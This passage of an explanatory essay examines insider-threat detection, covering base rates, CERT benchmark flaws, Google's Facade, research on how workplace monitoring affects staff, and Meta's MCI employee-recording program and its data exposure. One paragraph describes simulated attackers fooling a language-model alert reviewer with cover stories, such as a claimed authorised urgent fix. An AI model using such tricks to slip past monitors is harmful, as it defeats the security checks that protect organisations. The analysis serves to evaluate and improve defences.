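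This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy, and the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that it undermines intrusion detection. Erbacher argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that the field still has no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. One possible standard is that half the alerts should be correct. By the formula, when insiders are rare, this requires f to be about equal to b × d, so this company could flag only about one innocent employee in 2,000. Detecting every insider without reducing false alarms would only raise precision from 4.7 to 4.8 percent.

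The problem is far worse for an online service. Suppose 500 of its 500 million users are planning a serious attack. The same software would flag 495 of them along with about five million innocent people, so roughly one alert in 10,000 would be correct. OpenAI has the same kind of problem when it flags ChatGPT users.

Software that judges single events, such as opening a file, also has far more chances to be wrong. In *Facade*, a paper on Google's insider-threat system, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) calculate that a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent on 10 million events a day means 10,000 alerts a day.

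### The simulated companies used in most tests

To score a detector, researchers need to know who the insiders are. Companies rarely share their logs, so most researchers use the CERT datasets, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the company ExactData made for a US military research program. The datasets simulate about 500 days of logins, emails, web browsing and file copying at an invented organization, with a few scripted insiders. One logs in after hours, copies files to a removable drive and uploads data to WikiLeaks before leaving. Another, angry about layoffs, uploads documents to Dropbox.

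The releases differ greatly in how many insiders they contain. The counts for releases 4.2 and 5.2 come from *Insight-LLM* (2025), those for 6.2 from *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026), and the file sizes from *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025).

| Release | Simulated staff | Recorded activity | Planted insiders | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 32.8 million events | 70 | 7% |
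| 5.2 | 2,000 | 79.9 million events (10 GB) | 99 | 5% |
| 6.2 | 4,000 | 22 GB | 5 | 0.125% |

The detector from the earlier example, with 99 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms, would have a precision of 88 percent on release 4.2 and 11 percent on release 6.2. The makers' *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes* describe the amount of attack data in 4.2 as "unrealistically high". Yet Jurišić and Tomičić found that nearly half of the 131 studies they reviewed used 4.2, and fewer than a quarter used 6.2. They call the result a "performance bubble". Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, is also misleading, because software that never raised an alert would be 99.9 percent accurate on 6.2.

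*Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers then built a harder test in which AI agents played the staff of three 20-person organizations and carried out 15 kinds of attack. The average fell to 0.83, and the detectors did significantly worse when conditions differed from those they had been trained on.

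Results look more modest when researchers count daily alerts. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, requiring several kinds of evidence cut false alerts on release 4.2 from about 80 a day to 6, which is still about 2,300 a year at a company of 1,000 people. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found a similar trade-off on the same release. Simple behavioral baselines detected 89 percent of the attacks with 291 false alerts a day. Combining signals reduced false alerts to between 1.5 and 5.4 a day, but detected only about 46 percent of the attacks.

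### Why the scores may not carry over

Glasser and Lindauer, who made the CERT data, explain in *Bridging the Gap* that they chose most of the settings ad hoc because they had no comparable real data, and that real logs later turned out to be much messier. Researchers can use the CERT data to test whether software finds the heaviest users of USB drives, but not whether those people are more likely to be thieves, because Glasser and Lindauer made up the thieves' behavior.

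The simulation of innocent staff is a bigger problem. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that it generates ordinary activity by random sampling, which makes that activity much more predictable than real work, so tests may understate false alarms. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), the data also lacks the chat threads and work tickets that modern companies produce in bulk. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues offer a partial remedy in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* by blending fictional insiders into the recorded activity of real users. This makes the ordinary activity realistic, though the attacks are still invented.

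Detectors can also fit known attacks too closely and miss new ones. In Canale's simulation of a large technology company, the recommended system found 88 percent of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but 17 percent of other attacks.

Canale also tried real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover 58 days and include break-ins staged by testers. Signals for unusual behavior fired 32,000 times a day. When allowed 100 false alerts a day, the systems produced one correct alert, which covered 19 of the 169 staged cases. The test was hard because the systems had only login records. But many employers would want to start with those records alone, since they are among the least intrusive data to collect.

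### What works in real workplaces

The best public field test comes from Google, which has used Facade since 2018. Facade does not read documents. It looks at who has opened a file before and whether they work with the person opening it now. In theory, its ranking follows a ratio called lift:

lift = P(a, c) / (P(a) × P(c))

Here a is the access and c is the employee's context, such as their team and the people they meet. A low lift is suspicious, as when a chip designer with no ties to accounting opens a payroll table that only accountants use. Because of the division, a rarely opened file or an unusual job doesn't look suspicious in itself.

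Fifteen of Google's more than 100,000 employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for unreleased devices or the weights of AI models. If analysts had audited the ten people Facade ranked highest each day, they would have found three or four of the volunteers. That is 140 audits in total, or about 40 for each volunteer found. Random audits would probably have found nobody, so Facade is very useful for deciding whom to audit. The audits would still have missed most of the volunteers, and the calculation assumes that analysts recognize every attacker they audit. Kantchelian and colleagues also say that Facade can't catch someone who steals files related to their own work, which may be the files an insider can most easily take.

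Google says that Facade uncovered several unsuspected malicious events in its first weeks, but it does not say how many audits found nothing. Jurišić and Tomičić note that even academic studies rarely report how many alerts an analyst must review to find one insider. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) does discuss false positives. Its detector for malicious commands produced far more of them than the team expected, which the paper attributes to the base rate. The paper advises against letting such a detector raise alerts without further filtering.

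The evidence on how employers discover fraud is better. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases. According to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses*, 43 percent came to light after a tip, and a typical fraud had lasted 12 months when it was discovered. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* adds that 55 percent of the tips came from employees, and that tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audit, the next most common method. Yet in ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), a survey linked to the analytics vendor SAS, 82 percent of organizations said they used some form of data analytics against fraud.

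These figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered, and a colleague is more likely to notice a fake invoice than a file copied at night. But colleagues can also notice signs of a leak, as Jack Teixeira's colleagues did. Monitoring that makes staff afraid to speak up could therefore deprive an employer of its best source of information.

Software does much better when investigators already have a reason to look. Suppose one of the 40 people who opened a document leaked it. The base rate is then 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 2,000, and the same detector's precision rises from 5 to 72 percent. The FDA's audit of its document system, which singled out Robert Smith, was a search of this kind. So the European courts' demand for a concrete suspicion protects privacy and also makes an alert more likely to be right.

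A resignation might be such a reason. Gelman and colleagues cite a figure from DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, that 15 percent of departing employees stole sensitive intellectual property. If that were true, checking the files people download after giving notice would be much more productive than watching everyone. But DTEX benefits from a high number, and the number depends heavily on what DTEX counts as "sensitive" and as stealing.

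### Adding a second check

Security teams can reply that an alert only starts an inquiry and that they combine several signals before anyone acts. The arithmetic supports this reply. The company with five correct alerts and 100 false ones could add an independent check that confirms 90 percent of real insiders and wrongly confirms 5 percent of innocent people. About 4.5 insiders and five innocent people would remain flagged, so precision would rise from 5 to 47 percent.

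The improvement depends on the two checks being independent, meaning that an innocent person flagged by the first is no more likely than other innocent people to be flagged by the second. Suppose the first check flags engineers who log in late at night and the second flags large data transfers. An engineer repairing a failed transfer at midnight will trigger both. If the second check also flags half of the innocent people flagged by the first, 50 of them remain and precision is only 8 percent. An on-call schedule is a better second check because it contains information that the login record lacks.

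Even an independent second check may not be enough when the harm is extremely rare. At the online service with 500 million users, the same check would leave about 250,000 innocent people and 446 attackers flagged, so only about one alert in 560 would be correct.

A second check can also discard real cases. In Canale's simulation, a language model that reviewed the alerts removed about 90 percent of the false ones, but it also dismissed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. Simulated attackers fooled it with cover stories, such as a note that a team had authorized an urgent fix, and a real insider would know which stories sound normal. Canale then added a rule that sent the riskiest alerts to analysts regardless of the model's output. Of the attacks still left to the model, it dismissed none of 25 in three simulated runs, but four of 23 in three new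 runs.

The reply also works only if the inquiry is mild. Starting with the on-call schedule does almost no harm to the 100 innocent people, who may never know about it. But if the company starts with private messages, it has read those of 100 innocent people to find five insiders, even if it disciplines nobody. Gelman and colleagues also warn that a flood of false alerts may hide the few alerts that matter, weakening security.

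### Who gets the false alarms

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 500 of the company's 10,000 staff work nights, and the software wrongly flags 5 percent of them but only 0.8 percent of everyone else. The overall rate is about 1 percent, but night workers, who are 5 percent of the staff, get a quarter of the false alerts.

There is little evidence on how large such differences are in practice. A personal baseline should protect people who always work nights, because late logins are normal for them, whereas a fixed rule against late logins would flag them. The CERT data may encourage such fixed rules, because its makers intended after-hours logins in release 4.2 to be significant. They also did not simulate personal vacations, so tests on the data can't show what happens when someone returns from leave. With a 14-day baseline like the one Ghantasala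 and colleagues describe, a person returning after three weeks would have no recent history, and every application could look new.

Disabled staff may face similar problems. Someone who switches to dictation software after an injury will suddenly stop typing in the usual way, and someone with a chronic illness may work irregular hours. These risks are plausible, but researchers have barely measured them. Google says it checks that "certain categories of employees" are not over-represented among the people Facade flags, though it does not name the categories or publish the results.

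Other employers could easily do the same for night workers by comparing alerts across shifts. Doing it for disabled workers is harder because someone has to link alerts to health records, which are more sensitive than most of what the software collects. A team outside security could make the comparison and report only totals, but at a small company even the totals might identify people.

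## What monitoring does to the people watched

At a company that monitors 10,000 people, nearly all of them will do nothing that an analyst needs to investigate. But they are still monitored every day, which may change how they feel and behave if they know about it. Researchers have studied these effects for about 40 years, mostly in call centers and laboratories. They have fairly good evidence that monitoring is stressful, but conflicting findings on whether it improves conduct.

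### Stress without much gain in output

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, cover much of this research. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples. Both report the effects of monitoring as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

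| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (21 samples) | 0.11 (34 samples) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (11 samples) | −0.10 (16 samples) |
| Performance | 0.05 (37 samples) | −0.01 (32 samples) |
| Counterproductive behavior, such as loafing or theft | – | 0.09 (11 samples) |

These effects are small. Suppose an employer monitors half of its staff. With a correlation of 0.11, about 54 percent of the monitored half would have above-average stress, compared with 46 percent of the unmonitored half. With a correlation of 0.19, the figures would be about 58 and 42 percent. Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when people work under monitoring for hours a day over many years.

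Neither team found a reliable effect on performance overall. Ravid and colleagues found a slight improvement, 0.11, in how well people carried out their assigned tasks. But their figures come from a working paper, and in the published version, which used more samples, they concluded that there was no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

It is hard to measure how much stress monitoring causes. In laboratory studies, monitoring had no effect on stress (0.00), while in workplaces the correlation was 0.16. Laboratory tasks may be too trivial to show the effect. In one experiment, for example, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Workplace studies are more realistic, but most compare monitored and unmonitored people without assigning anyone at random. Simple, repetitive jobs are the easiest to monitor, and they may be stressful anyway. The workplace correlation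 therefore probably reflects some stress that the jobs would cause without monitoring.

Much of the evidence is also old or narrow. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and most took place in laboratories or call centers. A call center agent whose score changes with every call has more reason to feel watched than an engineer whose login records nobody opens without an alert. Neither meta-analysis tests that difference, so the figures are weak evidence of how the least intrusive kinds of security monitoring affect people.

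*Digital Surveillance*, a September 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, covers a wider range of tools and jobs. It draws on 122 studies and interviews with people from 11 organizations. Of the 38 studies on mental health, eight found harm from constant surveillance and six found harm from a lack of transparency, while two found that workers felt safer when the monitoring was for their safety. The results for physical health were more favorable. Thirteen studies found that monitoring can reduce the risk of injury, for example through wristbands that detect unsafe movements on construction sites, while four found that it raised the risk.

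These counts show which effects researchers have found, but not how large or common the effects are, because a study of a dozen workers is given the same weight as a study of thousands. GAO's earlier review, *Digital Surveillance of Workers*, is weaker evidence because it summarizes 217 public comments to the White House, and people with a grievance or a product to sell are more likely to comment.

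### When monitored people break more rules

Chase Thiel of the University of Wyoming and his colleagues found that monitoring may cause some of the misconduct it is meant to prevent. They first surveyed about 100 US employees. Monitored employees reported more misconduct, including taking unapproved breaks, deliberately working slowly and stealing office equipment. This could mean that monitoring provokes misconduct, or that employers with more misconduct monitor more.

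To separate these explanations, the team ran an experiment with 200 other US employees. The team told half of the employees that they would work under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a series of tasks with an opportunity to cheat. Those who expected surveillance were more likely to cheat (Mellor 2022).

In an interview with BRINK News, Thiel attributed this effect to a loss of agency. People usually follow rules partly out of fear of punishment and partly because they hold themselves responsible for their conduct. When an employer monitors them, they may start to feel that their conduct is the employer's responsibility, and their conscience restrains them less. The team also found that this happened less among people who thought their employer treated them fairly.

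The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the survey, but its participants, unlike a server who pockets cash, had no job to lose by cheating, and they had no history with the people watching them. The 11 samples that Siegel and colleagues pooled agree in direction with Thiel's results, with a correlation of 0.09, but all except one come from field settings, and they rely on employees' reports about themselves or their coworkers. The employer's reasons for monitoring could explain part of that correlation too.

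### Restaurants, hospitals and a software company

The best evidence that monitoring reduces theft comes from American restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in five chains that installed Restaurant Guard, a program that searched sales records for signs of theft by servers, such as canceling a sale after the customer had paid cash. The program sent managers a weekly report naming the servers involved.

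The vendor scheduled installations around its team's travel, not around how much theft each restaurant had. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare restaurants that had the program with those still waiting for it. Theft that the program could identify fell by 22 percent, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The drop grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, about 7 percent, and drink sales rose by about 10.5 percent.

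The rise in revenue is more than 100 times the measured drop in theft. Part of the rise may come from a drop in theft that the program did not detect. It flagged only cases too obvious for a server to explain away, and managers believed their real losses were much larger. Pierce and colleagues think servers also worked harder at selling, because they lived largely on tips and wanted to replace the money they could no longer steal. Tips rose slightly, which fits this explanation. Most of the improvement came because existing staff changed their behavior, and managers seem to have fired few people. Servers with a record of suspicious sales were more likely to leave, but usually not in the two weeks after a report about them.

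Servers might have switched to scams that the anti-theft software did not detect, but revenue would then probably not have risen so much. A bigger limitation is that the chains had chosen to buy the software, and their servers could replace the income from theft by earning more in tips. An engineer who stops copying files for a buyer has no similar way to replace the money.

Restaurant Guard and Thiel's experiment may have had opposite effects because servers could see exactly which acts would get them reported. Monitoring may deter misconduct that it reliably detects while making people less inclined to restrain themselves elsewhere. No study here tests both parts of that explanation, but a study of internet use at a Portuguese software company found something similar.

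*The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (Jiang, Siponen and colleagues, 2023) followed employees after their company began to monitor their internet use. At first they spent less time online for personal reasons, partly because they feared punishment, but four months later that effect had disappeared. According to *Discipline Employees for Wasting Time Online?* (Culverhouse, 2024), a summary from one researcher's business school, the effect lasted only about a month, probably because employees realized that no serious punishment would follow.

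Monitoring also made employees less willing to help the company in ways their jobs did not require, such as praising it to outsiders or defending its property, and this effect persisted. The effect matters for security because tips about suspicious colleagues are voluntary too. The concern is serious, but the evidence for it is modest because the study covered one company and did not assign employees to monitoring at random.

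Hospitals have seen a longer-lasting improvement from monitoring. Healthcare workers often neglect to wash their hands, which can spread infections. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2019) studied a system that electronically tracked individual caregivers' hand-washing. The study covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals over more than three years, according to WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Compliance rose at first, but it too gradually declined, and it fell below its original level where hospitals stopped the monitoring.

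That last drop suggests that some caregivers had come to wash their hands because they were monitored, and had lost part of their earlier habit by the time monitoring ended. If so, an employer that tries monitoring and then abandons it may end up worse off than before. Siegel and colleagues left hand-washing studies out of their meta-analysis because washing hands is a single, well-defined act. This was reasonable for measuring the effect on a whole job, but it also excluded the kind of task on which monitoring seems to work best.

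Some call center research is also favorable to monitoring. In *The Invisible Eye?*, which reports two field studies, more frequent assessment was associated with better call quality. But a call center can measure call quality fairly directly, whereas an employer looking for a leaker seldom knows what that person will do. Results from restaurants and call centers may therefore be a poor guide to how well general monitoring would deter insiders.

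### What people stop reading and saying

A chilling effect is harder to measure than stress or theft because the lawful acts people are deterred from leave no record. Staff at Meta openly protested the recording of their computer use, and three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI said they feared that colleagues would now disagree less openly. Neither case shows how many others decided to keep quiet.

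Researchers have therefore looked for sudden drops in traffic. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), looked for one after June 2013, when news reports based on Edward Snowden's files revealed how much internet traffic the National Security Agency (NSA) could see. He counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had climbed to about 3 million a month just before the revelations. Within two months they had fallen to about 2.2 million, and the upward trend had turned into a decline.

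Penney used interrupted time series analysis, which fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. If the second line starts much lower than the first one ended, the event may be the cause. The result depends heavily on what happened just before the event, and bombers had attacked the Boston Marathon in April 2013. Many people presumably looked up terrorism that spring because of the attack, and their interest would have faded by summer even without Snowden's disclosures. With only 32 monthly totals, a brief surge can tilt the whole first line.

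The page counts available at the time also left out Wikipedia's mobile site, so a reader who switched from a laptop to a phone looked like one who had stopped reading. Penney compared the terrorism articles with articles on other subjects, which helps because readers of all subjects were switching to phones. That comparison helps much less with the Boston bombing, which would mainly have drawn people to articles about terrorism. His results are consistent with a chilling effect, but the 27 percent drop is a poor estimate of its size.

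*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, makes the effect more plausible. It tracked Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. After June 2013, people searched less for the terms that independent raters had judged more likely to get someone into trouble with the US government. Comparing many terms makes it less likely that one news story explains the result, but the study, like Penney's, still depends on a change after June 2013.

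Researchers can use surveys to ask people about acts that leave no trace, such as avoiding a subject. Later in 2013, the writers' organization PEN American Center surveyed more than 500 American writers, and 16 percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. Writers worried about surveillance were probably more likely to answer, and people often misjudge their own reasons for acting or not acting. For example, a writer who dropped an article for lack of time may later remember doing so out of caution.

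Experiments can rule out coincidental news as an explanation because researchers randomly choose which participants are prompted to think about surveillance. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants that the NSA can monitor what people do online. All 255 then saw an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State and said how willing they would be to comment on it or share it. The reminder made people less willing to speak when they thought most Americans disagreed with them, particularly if they considered surveillance justified, but it did not silence people in general.

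This suggests that the average effect of surveillance can be small even when the effect on people with unpopular views is large. But the result comes from subgroups of a fairly small sample, where chance differences are common. Participants also only said how they would respond to a hypothetical post. An employee deciding whether to email an inspector general has more at stake, which might make the effect stronger, but also has more reason to speak, which might make it weaker.

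Evidence from workplaces is mostly testimony. GAO reports that some workers feel surveillance discourages them from forming unions. That is plausible, but these workers cannot say how many colleagues would otherwise have joined one. A better study would count requests to union representatives, or reports to an ethics hotline, at sites that start monitoring at different times, as the restaurants did.

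### Questions for a chatbot

None of these studies involved a chatbot whose maker might read the conversation. The effect on chatbot users could be stronger than on Wikipedia readers, because a question to a chatbot reveals more than a page view. A page view shows only that someone opened the article on arsenic, but a novelist who asks a chatbot how much arsenic would go unnoticed in a cup of tea can easily imagine how the question would look to a stranger. The effect could also be weaker, because a chat feels private and few people think about a monitoring policy while they type.

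In an older experiment, reported in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had participants answer health questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The experiment tested the effect of believing that a person was listening live, whereas a chatbot company's staff would normally read a conversation later, if at all. It still gives some reason to expect that people who learn that staff may read their chats will hold back more than people who think only software will read them.

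If a chatbot company receives fewer sensitive questions after it announces a new monitoring policy, some users may have stopped asking. Others may have moved to a competitor, asked the same question as part of a story or started running a model on their own computer. Some may have been planning a crime, and the policy is meant to deter them. But the company can't tell from the count alone how many were planning crimes and how many were, for example, novelists or teenagers with questions about drugs.

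Researchers could learn more by giving volunteers a set of sensitive but lawful questions to investigate, showing a random half of the volunteers a notice that staff may review their chats, and recording which questions each person uses the chatbot for. This would measure what people do instead of what they intend to do. It would probably underestimate the effect, because volunteers would know that a researcher is watching, so some who saw no notice would hold back too.

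### Which features change the effect

Employers often explain why they monitor, but it is unclear how much this helps. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring for safety or administrative reasons correlated with better task performance (0.20, ten samples), while monitoring without a stated reason did not (−0.05, eight samples). Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference between purposes. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* summarizes research in which the usual justifications did not improve people's view of the ethics of a company that monitored heavily. The correlation between monitoring and stress also varied little with the stated purpose. Ravid and colleagues found that it was between 0.15 and 0.19 for every purpose they could test, but no study had measured stress when the aim was to help employees improve.

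The evidence for transparency is more consistent. Across 13 samples with 3,559 people, openness about monitoring correlated at 0.24 with favorable attitudes toward work. Employees who knew more about the monitoring also tended to see their employer as fairer and more supportive. Ravid and colleagues could not test whether openness affects stress or task performance because too few studies had measured them. An employer can therefore expect openness to reduce resentment, but has much less reason to expect it to reduce stress.

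Control over the monitoring has a similar effect on attitudes (0.24, from ten samples) and on perceived fairness (0.26, from seven). Control here means that people can influence how or when the employer monitors them, for example by switching off a tracker during breaks. The figures support consultation only indirectly, because they don't measure the effect of having a say in the design, such as a works council's vote on which data the software may collect. Security monitoring can't be optional, so it can offer little control of this kind, but staff could still vote on its design.

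How much the employer collects matters too. More invasive monitoring was associated with worse attitudes (−0.17, from 17 samples) and worse performance (−0.22, from six). The performance figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.42 to almost zero, but on this evidence employers have little reason to expect that collecting more will make people work better.

Good evidence would be most useful on the use of monitoring results for discipline, but the evidence is poor. The Portuguese company's experience suggests that monitoring stops deterring people when nothing happens to those it catches. But many employees fear discipline, and seven of the 11 organizations in the later GAO review warned that employers may use tools for purposes they were not designed for, such as judging productivity with security software. Siegel and colleagues found lower job satisfaction where monitoring came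 with performance targets (−0.25), but only two samples had such targets.

According to Culverhouse, the researchers in Portugal suggested that a company could send employees a weekly record of their own internet use and let them correct themselves. Such feedback might add to stress. Siegel and colleagues found a much stronger link between monitoring and stress when the system gave people feedback (0.27) than when it did not (−0.02). But the difference may come from the setting, because all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, where monitoring rarely caused stress, and three of the four with feedback came from workplaces. A company could test whether the weekly record causes stress by sending it to a random half of its staff and asking both halves how stressed they are a few months later.

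## Meta's recording of employees' computer use to train AI

In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, started logging its employees' keystrokes to train AI. It was building agents to carry out office tasks and wanted them to learn from its staff how people use computers. Employers usually log keystrokes to catch misconduct or measure work. Meta's program, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), had no security purpose, but it collected much the same data as the most intrusive security tools.

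### "No opt out"

Reuters, which saw the internal memos, reported that MCI would run in work-related apps and websites on US employees' computers. It would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots. According to one memo, Meta's models still struggled with actions such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using a keyboard shortcut. In another, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while staff direct and review them.

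A spokesperson said Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance. He said safeguards would protect "sensitive content", but did not explain what they would leave out.

Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes Bosworth's answers to worried staff. When one asked about opting out, he replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Gmail was one of the approved apps, so he suggested that anyone concerned avoid checking personal email at work. He said the project had completed a privacy review of "the usual kind". The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

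Meta had told its staff about the recording, and US law requires little more than that. Meta did not install MCI on computers in Europe. The labor law scholar Valerio De Stefano told Reuters that the law there would probably prohibit it.

Unlike security monitoring, MCI could have been optional, since a model can learn to use a dropdown menu from volunteers. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes a leaked recording of a company meeting in which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that AI learns from "watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's staff were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. That might be a reason to record employees instead of contractors, but it does not explain why Meta had to record the employees who objected. Volunteers might have done less varied work, but Meta could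 have paid people in underrepresented jobs to take part.

### What the tool collected

On May 29, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported that MCI was collecting data from more than 200 apps and websites. Some employees complained that it had used up their monthly home internet allowance within days.

MCI also captured messages from people whose computers did not run it. Meta told staff abroad in a question-and-answer document that the tool would capture their emails and chats with US colleagues who had it enabled. So if an engineer in Dublin told her manager in California that she needed time off for surgery, her message could end up in the training data. Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold said the tool focused on how people interact with computers, not on what their screens show. That may describe what Meta wanted to learn, but the tool still collected what was on the screen.

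The same document described the records as "dissociated" from information identifying the employee. Meta said it therefore could not look up or delete any one person's data. This gives employees some protection against a curious manager, but it also means they cannot have a password or diagnosis they typed removed.

### The claim about security software

One employee analyzed MCI's log files with the help of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and posted the results internally. She concluded that Meta had built MCI on top of its existing data security software. This gave MCI access to employees' code changes, the web addresses they visited, the times their computers slept and woke, and anything they copied and pasted. She also found that MCI stored this data unencrypted, and so less securely than the security software did. In her view, Meta could use the data to build "a complete behavioral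 model of how a knowledge worker does their job".

Paul and Sterling report that other employees replicated the analysis, and that the post later disappeared. Arnold called its conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate", but would not discuss the specific claims or say whether Meta had removed the post. The replication is some evidence, but nobody outside Meta has been able to check the logs, so the claim remains unproven.

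If she was right, Meta's program is a hard test of purpose limitation. Security software has unusually deep access because an employer may need to know that someone pasted source code into a personal email. Staff may accept that access for security but not for anything else. The GDPR's factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one include how closely the two are linked, the relationship in which the data was collected, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards apply. Training office agents has little to do with detecting data theft. The employees could not refuse, a clipboard often holds passwords, and the agents might eventually replace the people who trained them. The GDPR mentions encryption as a safeguard, and by this account MCI lacked it.

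Meta could answer that it wasn't reusing security data, because it had announced a new purpose and then collected new data for it, and that it didn't matter which software collected the data. This is a reasonable reading of the rule, which limits what a company does with data, not which programs it installs. But Meta would then have to justify collecting each kind of data for training alone. It is hard to see why training a model to use menus requires data on when someone's laptop went to sleep. The employee's broader description of the project would explain it, but that was not the purpose Meta had given its staff.

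Building on security software also makes it easier to start collecting data for other purposes. A company that wants to read everyone's clipboard would normally have to install new software, which might prompt questions. If the security software already has that access, a new project may need only internal approval. This can also weaken security, because employees who suspect that the software is used to collect data for other projects have a reason to work around it.

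### The petition and the leak

In May, more than 1,600 employees signed a petition against MCI, warning that collecting the data risked "breaches and unauthorized disclosure". By September the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), which draws on reporting by Business Insider. Employees worried that the tool would capture passwords, credit card details and immigration documents, and some feared that it would help build their replacements.

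Meta made concessions in early June by letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. HNGN's *Meta Scales Back Plan To Track Employee's Computer Activity* (2026) reports that staff who handled sensitive work could also get limited opt-outs. Employees can pause the recording before booking a doctor's appointment, but not before something they can't foresee, such as a colleague's message about a divorce. The petition's organizers continued to demand that Meta scrap the program.

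The breach they had warned about came within weeks. On June 18, an employee discovered that staff across the company could open the MCI data. According to Outlook Business, Meta vice president Stephane Kasriel confirmed that a first attempt to fix the problem had failed. On June 22, Meta told staff in a security notice that employee data in 45,000 database tables had been exposed. According to documents seen by WIRED, the data included "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data". People Matters reports that Meta rated the incident SEV 2, on a scale where SEV 0 is the most serious.

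The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* attributes the exposure to wrongly set permissions, not a break-in by an outsider. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and suspended MCI while it investigated. Bosworth admitted that the program had not met the standards in its own privacy review, which makes his earlier reassurance about that review look weak.

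The "performance data" does not show that Meta broke its promise about performance assessments. If a manager wrote an appraisal on a recorded laptop, it would have entered the collection without anyone intending to use it. But while the tables were open, no technical control stopped other managers from reading them. Dissociating the records from employees' identities would not have helped much if the conversations revealed who was speaking. The program had no security purpose, and it made the company less secure because an insider looking for secrets would have found the tables useful.

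In mid-September, Business Standard reported that MCI was still suspended but not permanently canceled, and that participation would be optional if Meta brought it back. Meta had not explained how it had used the data or whether it had trained any models on it. If Meta had trained models on the data, deleting the tables would not remove the data's effect on them.

### The European questions

The GDPR can apply to a company outside the EU if it monitors the behavior of people inside it. Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that one question is whether MCI's capture of European messages was "incidental" or amounted to monitoring. Meta could say that it wanted to observe only its US staff and couldn't avoid capturing the other side of their conversations. But The Next Web's *Meta's employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) reports that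 NOYB considers the capture too routine to count as incidental. Meta had also predicted the capture in its own document for staff. It knows where its employees work, so it could probably have filtered out at least the emails and chat messages of those in Europe, though screenshots would have been harder.

Sardeli also thought MCI would have difficulty meeting the purpose limitation requirement. If an employee in Paris writes to a colleague to do her job, training a model on that message is, in Sardeli's view, "incompatible" with the reason she sent it. This objection is simpler than the one about security software because it does not depend on how Meta built the tool. Nobody disputes that MCI captured such messages, but it is unclear whether Meta trained on them.

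Deletion may be the most awkward issue for Meta. The GDPR lets people request a copy of their data and, in many circumstances, its deletion. A company that truly cannot tell whose data it holds is exempt from much of this duty. But removing the name from a record does not make it anonymous if its contents identify the writer. The engineer in Dublin might be easy to identify from a message about her surgery, her project and her manager. The law would then still protect her, but Meta would have built a system in which it could not find her message.

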